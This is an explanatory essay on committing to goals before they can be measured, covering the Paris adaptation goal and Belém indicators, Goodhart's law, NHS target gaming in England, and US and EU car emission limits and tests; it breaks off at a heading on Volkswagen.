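# Goal-Setting Before Measurement in Technology Governance

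## What does it mean to set a goal before it can be measured?

Governments, companies and international bodies often commit to an outcome before anyone can reliably measure progress toward it. The practice is common in environmental and development policy, and AI companies took it up around 2023. Its defenders argue that a commitment gives people a reason to develop the missing measure. Critics answer that people tend to pursue the first crude measure available instead of the goal itself. The international goal on adaptation to climate change is a convenient starting case because countries agreed on its first indicators ten years after setting it, and the negotiating record is public.

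### The global goal on adaptation

In Article 7 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments established a global goal for adaptation, which means adjusting to the effects of a changing climate, for instance by building flood defences or warning people of heatwaves. The goal is "enhancing adaptive capacity, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability to climate change". Scientists can track the treaty's temperature goal in degrees, but adaptation has no such unit. Progress depends on local risks, institutions and past development, according to *From aspiration to application* (2026), a briefing by the International Institute for Environment and Development in London. IGES, a Japanese environmental research institute, observed that readers could take the words "establish the global goal" as a promise of a quantitative goal, but that negotiators kept the rest of the sentence qualitative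 so that developed countries could accept it.

In 2015 governments left out nearly everything needed to measure the goal, including a unit, a baseline, a date and a list of things to count. Little happened until 2021, when they met in Glasgow and launched a two-year programme of workshops to work out what the goal should mean in practice. In Dubai in 2023 they adopted eleven targets. Seven concern themes (water, food, health, ecosystems, infrastructure, livelihoods and cultural heritage) and four concern the stages of adaptation work, from assessing risks to monitoring results. They then started a second two-year programme to find indicators, so, as in 2015, they had set the targets before deciding how to measure them.

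The search was large and hurried. In September 2024 the officials running the talks appointed 78 experts, who faced roughly 10,000 candidate indicators. Governments capped the list at 100 that November and, by mid-2025, had sent the experts more than 50 pieces of guidance. But governments never settled what the indicators were for, and IIED's researchers traced much of the trouble to this. An indicator that governments can add up across the world has to differ from one that helps a single ministry learn from its mistakes.

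The experts delivered 100 indicators in September 2025. Two months later, in the final days of the Belém conference, the Brazilian presidency proposed a different list of 59, which governments adopted. *Next Steps for the Belém Adaptation Indicators* (2026), a paper from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American policy institute, records objections from several groups of countries after the adoption, along with doubts about whether the new indicators were scientifically sound. It also notes that governments had criticised the experts' list, and that a number of the adopted indicators stayed close to it. Still, in a report that the UN's climate change body published before the conference (UNFCCC, 2025), the experts had asked readers to treat their indicators as an interconnected set, which negotiators broke up in a few days.

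UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), the official record, lists all 59 indicators in full, 38 for the seven themes and 21 for the four stages. Some look like ordinary statistics, such as the level of water stress, or the number of people per 100,000 who are dead or missing after climate-related hazards. Others are much harder to picture as a figure in a table, such as the "level of resilience of ecosystems" or the share of health facilities that could withstand climate hazards under different warming scenarios. Cultural heritage has five indicators, including one on digitising it, while infrastructure and human settlements together have two.

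### Goals, targets, metrics and proxies

A *goal* is a stated outcome that a body commits to, whether or not anyone can yet measure it, such as reducing vulnerability to climate change. A *target* is a goal with a level and usually a date. Climate negotiators use "target" more loosely for all eleven items from Dubai, though the one on water begins with "significantly reducing" scarcity and contains no figure. The item on early warning fits the stricter sense because it commits every country to have a warning system for multiple hazards by 2027.

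A *metric* is a defined procedure for turning observations into a number or category that people use to judge progress. The UN calls this an *indicator*. By this definition, many of the Belém indicators are not yet metrics, because they name a quantity but not the procedure for measuring it. IIED's researchers pointed out that a civil servant could read all 59 and still not know exactly what to measure, where to find the data or how often to update them. Governments have asked for better methods and metadata (the definitions, sources and units behind each figure) by November 2027, twelve years after the Paris Agreement.

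A *proxy* is a metric that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The infrastructure target is to keep essential services running through floods and storms. Its two indicators are the share of settlement-upgrading programmes that include adaptation measures and the share of vulnerable infrastructure and settlements that have moved somewhere safer. Both are proxies, because neither measures whether the water supply failed in a flood.

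*Validity* is how well a metric captures what its users want to know. The relocation indicator has an obvious validity problem, because a town that builds a good sea wall and stays where it is adds nothing to the figure. A less obvious problem affects the 19 of the 59 indicators, including the level of poverty, to which negotiators attached the phrase "as an outcome of adaptation actions". Counting poor people is a familiar task, but working out how many fewer there are because of adaptation requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, when harvests, wages and wars are all changing too. The decision contains no method for making that estimate.

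*Gaming* is improving a metric without improving the outcome it stands for. One health indicator is the proportion of practitioners who have received support in building their capacity on climate and health. A ministry could report 100% by sending every nurse a half-hour online course, though at present it would have little reason to. Developing countries had worried that the indicators might come to decide who qualifies for support, and governments agreed in Belém that the indicators are voluntary, that they are not a basis for comparing countries, and that no fund may make them a condition of access. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target, assumes that the results have consequences. The Belém terms leave almost none, which also removes much of the pressure to measure well.

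They also settle who controls the measure. *COP30*, a report from the Belém talks by the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, describes the Arab Group of countries arguing against any single methodology, while Japan wanted to keep the experts' list "precisely to avoid politicising the process". The Arab Group's position largely prevailed. The adopted decision rules out global standardised methods and data collection, yet governments also want to combine the results for the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. It is hard to see how they can fully do both, because if each country decides for itself what a resilient clinic is, the world total will add together different things.

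### Why a measure may be missing

"Nobody can measure it" is a complaint that covers three quite different situations, and each needs its own remedy.

Some goals are set before there is an agreed method for measuring them. The Belém decision, for example, neither defines ecosystem resilience nor provides a scale for it. Often the obstacle is scientific, but it can be purely political. Governments in Belém also called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035. Money is easy to count and choosing a base year requires no research, but governments have not agreed on the sum to be tripled. *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (Hong, 2026) reports that a year later the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, objected that they could not plan against a goal without "a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking".

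*A method exists but the data do not.* Deaths from climate-related hazards are simple to express as a rate. Lancet Countdown's *Health Evidence to Inform Adaptation Discussions at COP31* (2026) explains that a country has to register deaths and their causes to calculate that rate, and that the health indicators as a group also draw on disease surveillance, health facilities, workforce records and emergency management. Lancet Countdown researchers estimated that there were 710,000 heat-related deaths worldwide in 2023 and attributed 71.5% of them to climate change, so a method for global estimates exists, at least for heat. But a health ministry with patchy death registration cannot get a dependable national figure from that method. A better formula would not help the ministry, which needs clerks, clinics and a budget.

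*Method and data both exist, but the method is weak.* Any government can easily report whether it has a national adaptation plan, but the plan may never be carried out. This situation is the easiest to overlook because the table has no blank cells. IIED recommends first testing a small group of indicators to find out what is workable now, and the OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026) also favours early testing, which exposes gaps in the data and unclear definitions. Both are right that such problems are rarely found without testing. But a pilot that selects indicators for feasibility will probably favour those that count plans, and the habits countries form in a pilot can last.

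Negotiators have begun to make some of these distinctions. Their draft decision of 19 November 2026, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), proposes a technical task force that would write a factsheet for each of the 59 indicators and sort the indicators by whether methods are available, partly available or missing. Because the sorting would consider only methods, an indicator of whether plans exist could be placed in the best category while revealing very little about anyone's safety.

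The timetable in that draft was also tight. Countries would nominate experts by the end of February 2027 and the task force would finish in November, leaving about nine months for the 59 factsheets. The OECD had wanted the task force to have its mandate by June 2026. Hindustan Times' *At stake this COP31* (2026), published as the conference opened in Antalya, Turkey, warned that a full count of the world's adaptation could slip to 2033 if countries failed to launch it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments adopted a decision on the adaptation goal at Antalya, though the conference's main political agreement fell through.

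### Missing measures and missing technology

Setting a goal before it can be measured is easy to confuse with setting one before the technology to meet it exists. When the United States Congress ordered deep cuts in car exhaust pollutants in 1970, laboratories could already measure them, but car makers had no proven device for removing them. Climate adaptation is closer to the reverse. Engineers know how to build sea walls and run warning systems, but it is hard to say how much safer these make people.

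Whether a goal can be measured affects accountability. If a company misses a measurable limit, the failure is visible, and people can move on to debating penalties or extensions. If nobody can measure the outcome, an organization may fail for years without anyone being able to show it, or succeed and get no credit.

A regime is *goal-first* when it commits to a goal before a credible metric for that goal exists. Four well-known cases fit the description to very different degrees:

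| Case | Commitment | What people could measure at the time | Goal-first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emission limits (United States, 1970) | Deep cuts in exhaust pollutants within about five years | Exhaust gases in a laboratory test; much less about emissions on the road | Mostly not: the technology was missing |
| Sustainable Development Goals (United Nations, 2015) | 17 goals for 2030, from ending poverty to protecting the oceans | Established statistics for some targets; no agreed method, or few data, for others | Yes, for part of the list |
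| Corporate climate pledges (mostly after 2015) | Net zero, or a percentage cut, by a stated year | A company's own emissions and those from the electricity it buys; only rough estimates for suppliers and customers | Partly |
| AI companies' safety frameworks (from 2023) | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability | Some abilities, through early tests; no agreed way to tell when a model had crossed the line | Mostly yes |

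Common rules for carbon accounting already existed when most companies made their climate pledges, and some companies had published emissions figures for years. The rules were weakest on emissions from suppliers and customers, which make up most of the total for many firms. Any weakness in corporate climate reporting may therefore come from the old accounting rules as much as from setting a goal early, so the pledges are only partial evidence for or against setting goals first.

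### What may happen after an early goal

Supporters of early goals expect a *forcing effect*, in which the commitment makes people build technology or metrics they would not otherwise have built. Sceptics expect *lock-in*, in which the first metric persists after better ones exist because rules, investments or reputations depend on it.

The adaptation goal offers some support for the forcing effect. Without a treaty commitment, 78 experts would probably not have sifted 10,000 indicators. Yet the commitment alone produced little for six years. Work sped up after governments agreed in Glasgow to a programme with an end date, which suggests that the deadline did more than the goal to force progress. It is too early to look for lock-in. Governments have scheduled a review of the indicators for 2029, after the next global stocktake, and IIED's researchers want them to treat the 59 indicators as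 a first package that will change with use. Kimura (2026) also found methodological and structural problems to resolve before that stocktake, in a policy brief for the United Nations University, *Promoting Effective Usage of the Belém Adaptation Indicators*. By 2029, however, some countries will have built reporting systems around the current list and will have a reason to defend it.

An early goal can also end in *quiet redefinition*, where the body keeps the words but changes what counts as meeting them. Many of the indicators for the four stages of adaptation work concern administration, such as whether a country has a plan or publishes its findings. If those are the ones governments manage to report, "reducing vulnerability" could come to mean having a plan, without anyone deciding that it should.

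The body may also *drop* the goal. The date passes, officials stop reporting, and a new goal with a later date appears. This outcome is hard to study because a dropped goal leaves little evidence. All four cases in the table lasted long enough to acquire metrics that people could argue over, so they are better evidence of what happens to early goals that survive than of how often early goals are dropped.

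## How could an early goal improve measurement, and how could it spoil it?

An early goal makes people care about a number that few cared about before. Some will want the number to be accurate, and others will want it to look good. The case for committing early depends on the people who want accuracy having enough money and authority to get it. The case against draws on economics, statistics and the record of public services, where people under pressure to show results have often made them look better than they were.

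### The case for committing early

Supporters of early goals point out that governments may be willing to agree on something difficult for only a few weeks around a summit, a scandal or an election, and the majority may be gone by the time a good metric is ready. The adaptation goal is an example, because developed countries could accept its wording only while it stayed qualitative. But a goal without numbers passes easily partly because it commits no one to much. Biermann, Kanie and Kim (2017), in *Global Governance by Goal-Setting*, list the features that make "governance through goals" new, among them the non-binding status of the Sustainable Development Goals, their weak institutions and the wide leeway they leave to states. Those features help governments to agree but also let them do very little afterwards.

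The argument for early goals also assumes that a commitment creates demand and money for measurement. A good metric is expensive, and few organizations have a reason to pay for one until somebody has to report progress. Once a ministry must publish a figure every year, it needs statisticians, and journalists and opponents have something to check. This is plausible, but the commitment may create demand for a number without creating demand for an accurate one. A minister who has promised progress needs a figure by a certain date and would prefer one that shows improvement.

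That leaves revision to rescue a rough first metric. The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin gave the idea its fullest form in *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of the European Union, and called it experimentalist governance. It runs in a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies together set broad goals and provisional ways of measuring them.
2. Local bodies pursue the goals however they think best.
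3. In return, they report regularly and let their peers compare their results with those of others who took a different route.
4. Everyone revises the goals, metrics and procedures in the light of the comparison, and the cycle starts again.

Sabel and Zeitlin say this works only if nobody can be sure of the best solution in advance and no single party can impose its own.

In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Sabel and the political scientist David Victor took the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as their model. Governments committed to cutting ozone-destroying chemicals before industry had substitutes for every use. Committees staffed largely by engineers from the firms that used the chemicals reported on what worked. Governments then tightened the schedule as substitutes appeared and granted exemptions where none did. The protocol is a strong example of setting a goal before all the technology to meet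 it exists, but not before progress can be measured, since governments could count tonnes of the chemicals from the start. Revising a metric is likely to meet more resistance than revising a schedule, because it can change how well a firm appears to have done already as well as how much it still has to do.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each bank chose the definition that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the measures that the banks had chosen fared worst. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something.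 The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies this remark as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart called his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also pointed out that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met, so manipulation can suit them too, and they may hold back when they notice it. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", leaves this out. That wording comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers.

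Goodhart described a measure that stops being informative, and Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the measured activity itself gets worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's original statement that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Around 1970, contractors in a school programme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test, and they taught the pupils the answers to items on it. The scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and lessons that might have taught them something were spent memorising answers.

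El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, defined a similar distinction mathematically. Under a weak Goodhart's law, pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and under a strong one it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. This result is hard to apply to a goal that nobody can yet measure, because nobody can compare the measure with the goal to see how the gaps are distributed.

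Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which the link between a proxy and a goal can fail:

- *Regressional.* Any imperfect measure is partly noise, so the highest scorers are partly lucky. If real performance and noise vary equally, and both follow the usual bell curve, a school that scores ten points above average is probably only about five points better than average. This happens even if everyone is honest, and no choice of metric avoids it entirely.
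- *Extremal.* The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for.
- *Causal.* Acting on the relationship changes it. A planner who uses wind data to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial.* Somebody with other aims exploits the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

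A goal-first regime is exposed to all four. Its metric is new and so probably noisy, and a demanding target may push people well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the metric. Longer records and better instruments would reduce the noise and reveal more about the extremes. They would do little to stop people from gaming the metric, as the cobra breeders did. That would take inspection or a different reward.

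### Rewarding what can be measured

A target can do damage even if nobody cheats. Around 1990, people in the United States disagreed over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing, and would teach only what was on the test. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model in which this can happen.

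In the simplest version an employer values two tasks but can measure only one. The worker divides effort between them at some personal cost, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured performance. If the employer wants some of both tasks, the best reward is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator lowers the reward when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

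Suppose that extra effort on either task is worth 10 and the measure has no noise, so the denominator is 1. If the tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is zero and the best reward is 10. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best reward falls to 5. If the tasks draw on a single pool of attention, C₁₂ equals C₂₂ and the best reward is zero, even though the measure has no noise.

Holmstrom and Milgrom applied the same reasoning to home repairs. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot easily measure care or helpful advice. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline. The builder still works for a fixed fee, since the model assumes that people will do some work without extra pay.

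Where two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the model recommends a larger reward, so this is not a general argument against targets. If teaching basic reading also makes it easier to teach argument, for example, a teacher should perhaps get a bonus for reading scores. For an early goal, though, most of what matters is unmeasured at the start, so the model favours weak rewards until the metrics improve. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that a commitment will create demand for measurement, since a target with weak rewards creates little demand. One possible solution is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. By analogy, a government could pay one body to improve a metric and use that metric to judge a different body.

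### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 the government gave every National Health Service trust in England an annual rating of zero to three stars. Trusts run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The ratings covered about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most, and managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had the same kind of health service without the ratings. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) used this difference as a natural experiment. Bevan had worked on the ratings at the health inspectorate, which gives the paper's criticisms more weight.

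Reported performance improved greatly. The share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. Bevan and Hood's companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), reports that the number of people waiting more than twelve months for a first planned hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. One of 17 comparable trusts met it in the year to March 2000, before it affected their ratings, and 14 did five years later. The Welsh ambulance service had the same target but no ratings, and its figure stayed at about 50% between 2001 and 2004.

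Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a spike of arrivals just under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a limit on patients' time on trolleys by moving the trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

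The worst case fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model closely. Eye clinics in Bristol met the waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood thought that nobody could say how much of the improvement was real, because there was no systematic audit of the figures. The surveys they cite allow a rough estimate for emergency departments. In 2004/05 the official share of patients who spent less than four hours there was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed said that they had. Patients did notice an improvement, since the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier. For waiting lists, the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked data at 55 trusts and concluded that the errors did not undermine the national trend. The health-policy writer Nicholas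 Timmins later had "no doubt" that the regime had worked on waiting times, according to an account of this research by the LSE, Bevan's university.

The targets did less to improve the measurement itself. Auditors found in 2004 that most of the computer systems used to record emergency waits were older than the regime, and some were over ten years old. The government later moved responsibility for checking data quality to a body with no staff in hospitals. Bevan and Hood called the lack of checking an "audit hole" and added that a suspicious reader might think ministers had chosen not to look for gaming in figures that made them look successful. Waiting times are also among the easiest things in medicine to measure, so a regime that begins with a much weaker metric would probably have more trouble.

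### What a loose metric is worth

Gaming a metric also gives people a reason to resist better metrics later. Suppose a firm has to report a 30-unit cut in pollution. Real cuts cost $5 per unit. Accounting changes, such as a more flattering estimate, cost $1 per unit, but the rules allow at most 20 units of them. The firm uses all 20 and makes real cuts for the other 10, spending $70 in total. If a regulator then considers a tighter metric that allows only 5 units of accounting changes, the firm has a reason to oppose it, because its spending would rise to $130.

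| | Loose metric | Tighter metric |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting changes, at 1 each | 20 | 5 |
| Real cuts, at 5 each | 10 | 25 |
| Reported cut | 30 | 30 |
| Cost to the firm | 70 | 130 |

The firm would report a cut of 30 under either metric, but the tighter one would raise its real cut from 10 to 25. That would cost the firm 60 more, because it would replace 15 accounting changes with real cuts at an extra 4 each. Gaming therefore leads to lock-in, because the firm would spend up to 60 on lawyers, consultants and lobbying to keep the loose metric.

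The loose metric was worth nothing to the firm until the target made it worth 60, which is a good reason to settle the metric before setting a target. But without a target, hardly anyone would have paid for a better metric, and it is hard to see a way around this.

If each real unit is worth 8 to the public, the extra 15 under the tighter metric are worth 120, twice what they cost the firm. But the 120 is spread over many people, few of whom will attend a consultation on accounting rules, while the 60 falls on one company that will certainly be represented there. A competitor that can make real cuts for 1 each is a more promising ally, because it pays 30 under either metric and would like its rival to pay 130.

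### Signs to look for

Nobody can compare a proxy with a goal that nobody can measure, but outsiders can still watch how people treat the proxy.

*Who pays for new metrics?* If most of the money for new methods comes from the parties being measured, some of it is probably meant to defend the equivalent of the 60. Money from statistical agencies, investors or low-cost competitors is a better sign. Industry funding alone proves little, because the people with the most technical knowledge often work for the firms being measured, as they did on the Montreal committees. It matters more whether the metric's developers can publish a result that their funder dislikes.

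Outsiders can test whether a revision tightens or loosens the metric by applying the new rules to old results. In the example, the firm that reported 30 under the loose metric would fall to 15 under the tighter one, 10 from real cuts and 5 from accounting changes. A single revision that improves everyone's past results may be an honest correction, because early metrics can undercount. If revision after revision favours the parties being measured, honest correction becomes a poor explanation.

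Hard targets should produce some failures, so an unbroken record of success deserves a closer look, as do results that bunch just inside the limit. Organizations occasionally report their own failures. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and then suspended the programme. Usually, somebody with no stake in the figure has to uncover the failures. A health inspectorate found the gap between 96% and 77% in English emergency departments by asking patients.

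## What happened when car makers faced limits they could not yet meet?

American car makers in the early 1970s had a harder task than English hospital managers had thirty years later. A hospital can cut waiting times by hiring staff or working faster, but in 1970 no car maker had a device ready for mass production that could remove 90% of the pollutants from exhaust. Congress ordered the cut with a deadline about five years away, and the makers achieved most of it, several years late. The laboratory tests used for car emission limits have a more mixed record, especially in Europe, where officials came to use one test for a purpose it did not suit.

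### The 1970 law and its tests

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold there. The county's lawyer replied that any such rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until somebody had perfected a device and put it on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Congress took the opposite view in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor in the Senate, accepted that the law might require industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

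A *technology-forcing* standard sets an emission limit and a deadline, and leaves manufacturers to find a technology not yet in wide commercial use. Under the National Research Council's definition, the technology should also already have worked in an experiment or pilot. The catalytic converter met that condition because Eugene Houdry had invented and built the first one long before 1970.

Methods for measuring emissions were further ahead than the technology for reducing them. Federal limits had applied to new cars since the 1968 model year, and by 1970 the official test ran a car on rollers through seven driving conditions while instruments analysed its exhaust. Even so, officials changed the procedure twice after the law passed. *Evolution of Federal Light-Duty Mass Emission Regulations* (1973), an engineering paper, describes the seven-mode test and its replacements for 1972 and 1975.

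The changes to the test mattered because Congress had written the limit as a 90% cut, which requires a starting figure, and the same car gives a different figure in each test. Engineers therefore ran several groups of cars through more than one test to work out conversion factors. For cars built before any controls, the factor between the seven-mode test and the 1972 test came from only 30 vehicles.

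Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give the resulting limits in grams per mile and show what became of the deadlines:

| Pollutant | Original limit and date | Limit and date after the delays |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) | 0.41 by 1975 | 0.41 by 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 by 1975 | 3.4 by 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 by 1976 | 1.0 by 1981 |

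The 1970 law set a goal ahead of measurement only for emissions on ordinary roads, which nobody had a routine way to check for decades afterwards.

### The court case and the converter

The law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if car makers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether the makers' difficulties were real. This was a separate measurement problem, because the EPA could test existing cars but had to predict what makers could mass-produce two or three years later.

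In 1972 the EPA's first head, William Ruckelshaus, refused to suspend the 1975 limits. International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler challenged the refusal in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973). According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the court held that the agency must explain, with reasons, how reliable its prediction was, particularly where it departed from expert findings. The agency also had to weigh the harm of a needless delay, which meant somewhat dirtier air for a year, against the harm of a wrongful refusal, which could have stopped companies from selling cars.

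The case went back to Ruckelshaus, who granted the suspension in April 1973 and set interim limits for 1975 that were still strict enough to make car makers adopt the catalytic converter. According to a 1975 article in the Congressional Record, the 1975 models were 83% of the way to the final goal.

The first converters passed exhaust over small amounts of platinum, palladium and rhodium, which helped carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen. They needed unleaded petrol, because lead made the catalyst less effective. None of the 1974 models sold in the United States had a catalyst, but more than 80% of the 1975 models did. Removing nitrogen oxides as well took a three-way catalyst, which works only if the engine keeps its mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range. Makers controlled the mixture with oxygen sensors and onboard computers, and 69% of 1981 models had three-way catalysts,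 fuel injection or both.

In 1975 President Ford asked Congress to relax the schedule, citing fuel economy and possible health risks from the converters (White House, 1975). Two years later Congress postponed the deadlines again and weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which reduced the required cut from 90% to about 75%.

### Why the makers took the law seriously

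*Implementing technology-forcing policies*, by the economists Gerard and Lave (2005), examines how the 1970 amendments led to advanced emission controls. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, report that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. They also cite Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law. If so, the size of the goal alone did not persuade firms to invest, and they also had to expect a penalty.

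At about the same time, another new federal agency ordered the same companies to fit "passive" crash protection, such as airbags, by 1973, and progress was slow and uneven. Gerard and Lave argued in one paper that the two cases differed because the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, which gave makers a reason to keep lobbying it. Ruckelshaus, by contrast, wrote in EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973) that the law gave the agency's head only one power to affect how the limits applied, which was to grant a short suspension. Anything more needed an Act of Congress. Gerard and Lave's later paper, *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), compared the two cases again and attributed much of the difference to how agencies carried out the rules.

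Lee and colleagues thought this explanation incomplete because it treats the technology as a "black box". Converters and airbags posed different engineering problems and depended on different suppliers. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the agency's credibility from the effect of the task's difficulty. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart 2018) lists credible enforcement as one of twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, none of them sufficient alone. One of Hart's examples is California's 1990 order for zero-emission vehicles. Regulators could easily check whether a car had an exhaust pipe, but makers saw no affordable way to comply. They lobbied and sued for a decade, and the state scaled the rule back.

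Competition also helped. In 1969 the government sued the big Detroit companies for colluding to suppress emission controls. Hart credits Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to car parts, with introducing the catalytic converter. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that people underrate California, whose tough standards in the early 1970s also pushed makers towards the converter.

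The EPA could also check compliance itself. A maker had to submit test data and obtain a certificate before selling a model, and the agency could later test cars already on the road and order recalls. In November 1978 it ordered Chrysler to recall all its 1975 cars with either of two engine types, and a court reviewed the order. Such an order requires a test that both sides can run, in this case putting a car on rollers and measuring its emissions in grams. No comparable test exists for the "level of resilience of ecosystems" in the adaptation indicators.

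*Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough later assessment, supports the view that the limits worked. The researchers used data on nearly every new car and light truck sold in the United States from 1972 to 2020, plus 65 million tests of used vehicles. Air pollution per mile from new vehicles had fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s. To separate the effect of the limits from general technical progress, they used differences in the limits between California and the other states, and across vehicle types, pollutants and years. They concluded that the limits caused 50% to 100% of the decline. Used vehicles showed a similar pattern, including in roadside measurements, so the improvement was not confined to the laboratory.

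They also found that the policy cost more than it needed to. Limits on new cars do little about old ones, which produce most of the pollution, and by raising the price of new cars they encourage people to keep old ones longer. A tax on each car's actual pollution would avoid this, but the test used to approve new models was not good enough for taxing individual owners, and measuring every car accurately would be too expensive.

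### How a laboratory test works

In a laboratory test, a driver runs a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while equipment collects the exhaust. Dividing the weight of each pollutant by the distance gives grams per mile or kilometre. DieselNet's *FTP-75* describes the American sequence of 1975. The car starts cold and covers about 7.5 miles of simulated city driving with frequent stops. The driver then switches the engine off for ten minutes, restarts it warm and repeats the first 505 seconds.

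A fixed driving sequence makes cars comparable, but makers also know exactly which driving conditions count. The top speed in the American test was about 57 miles an hour, so a car could pass without being tested at higher motorway speeds. In *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995), the EPA proposed a supplementary test to address the old one's shortcomings. It adopted the revisions in *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996), more than 20 years after the 1975 procedure took effect.

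In 2009 the European Union limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars. No converter removes this gas, so cutting it means burning less fuel or using electricity. Officials relied on the existing laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) points out that its designers had not meant it to measure average fuel use or carbon dioxide.

The comparison between official and road emissions comes mainly from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, which used drivers' own records of their fuel purchases. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that road emissions exceeded the official figure by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. A 2016 car with an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre would therefore emit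 about 164 on the road.

Car makers produced much of this gap without breaking the rules. The 2014 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* describes them as using "permitted flexibilities" and says that it does not mean to incriminate them. The 2015 edition estimated that leeway in the laboratory procedure explained more than half the gap. About a tenth came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which turn the engine off when the car is stopped and save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving. Some of the rest came from air conditioning, which drivers use but the test did not count.

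Between 2009 and 2020, the official average CO2 emissions of new cars fell by 26%, while the estimated average on the road fell by 12%. This was gaming, because the metric improved much faster than the outcome. The EU adopted its limits in 2009, and the ICCT published its first comparison of official and road emissions in 2012. But the weak test was not replaced until September 2017, and makers could register cars approved under it until 2019.

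### Volkswagen

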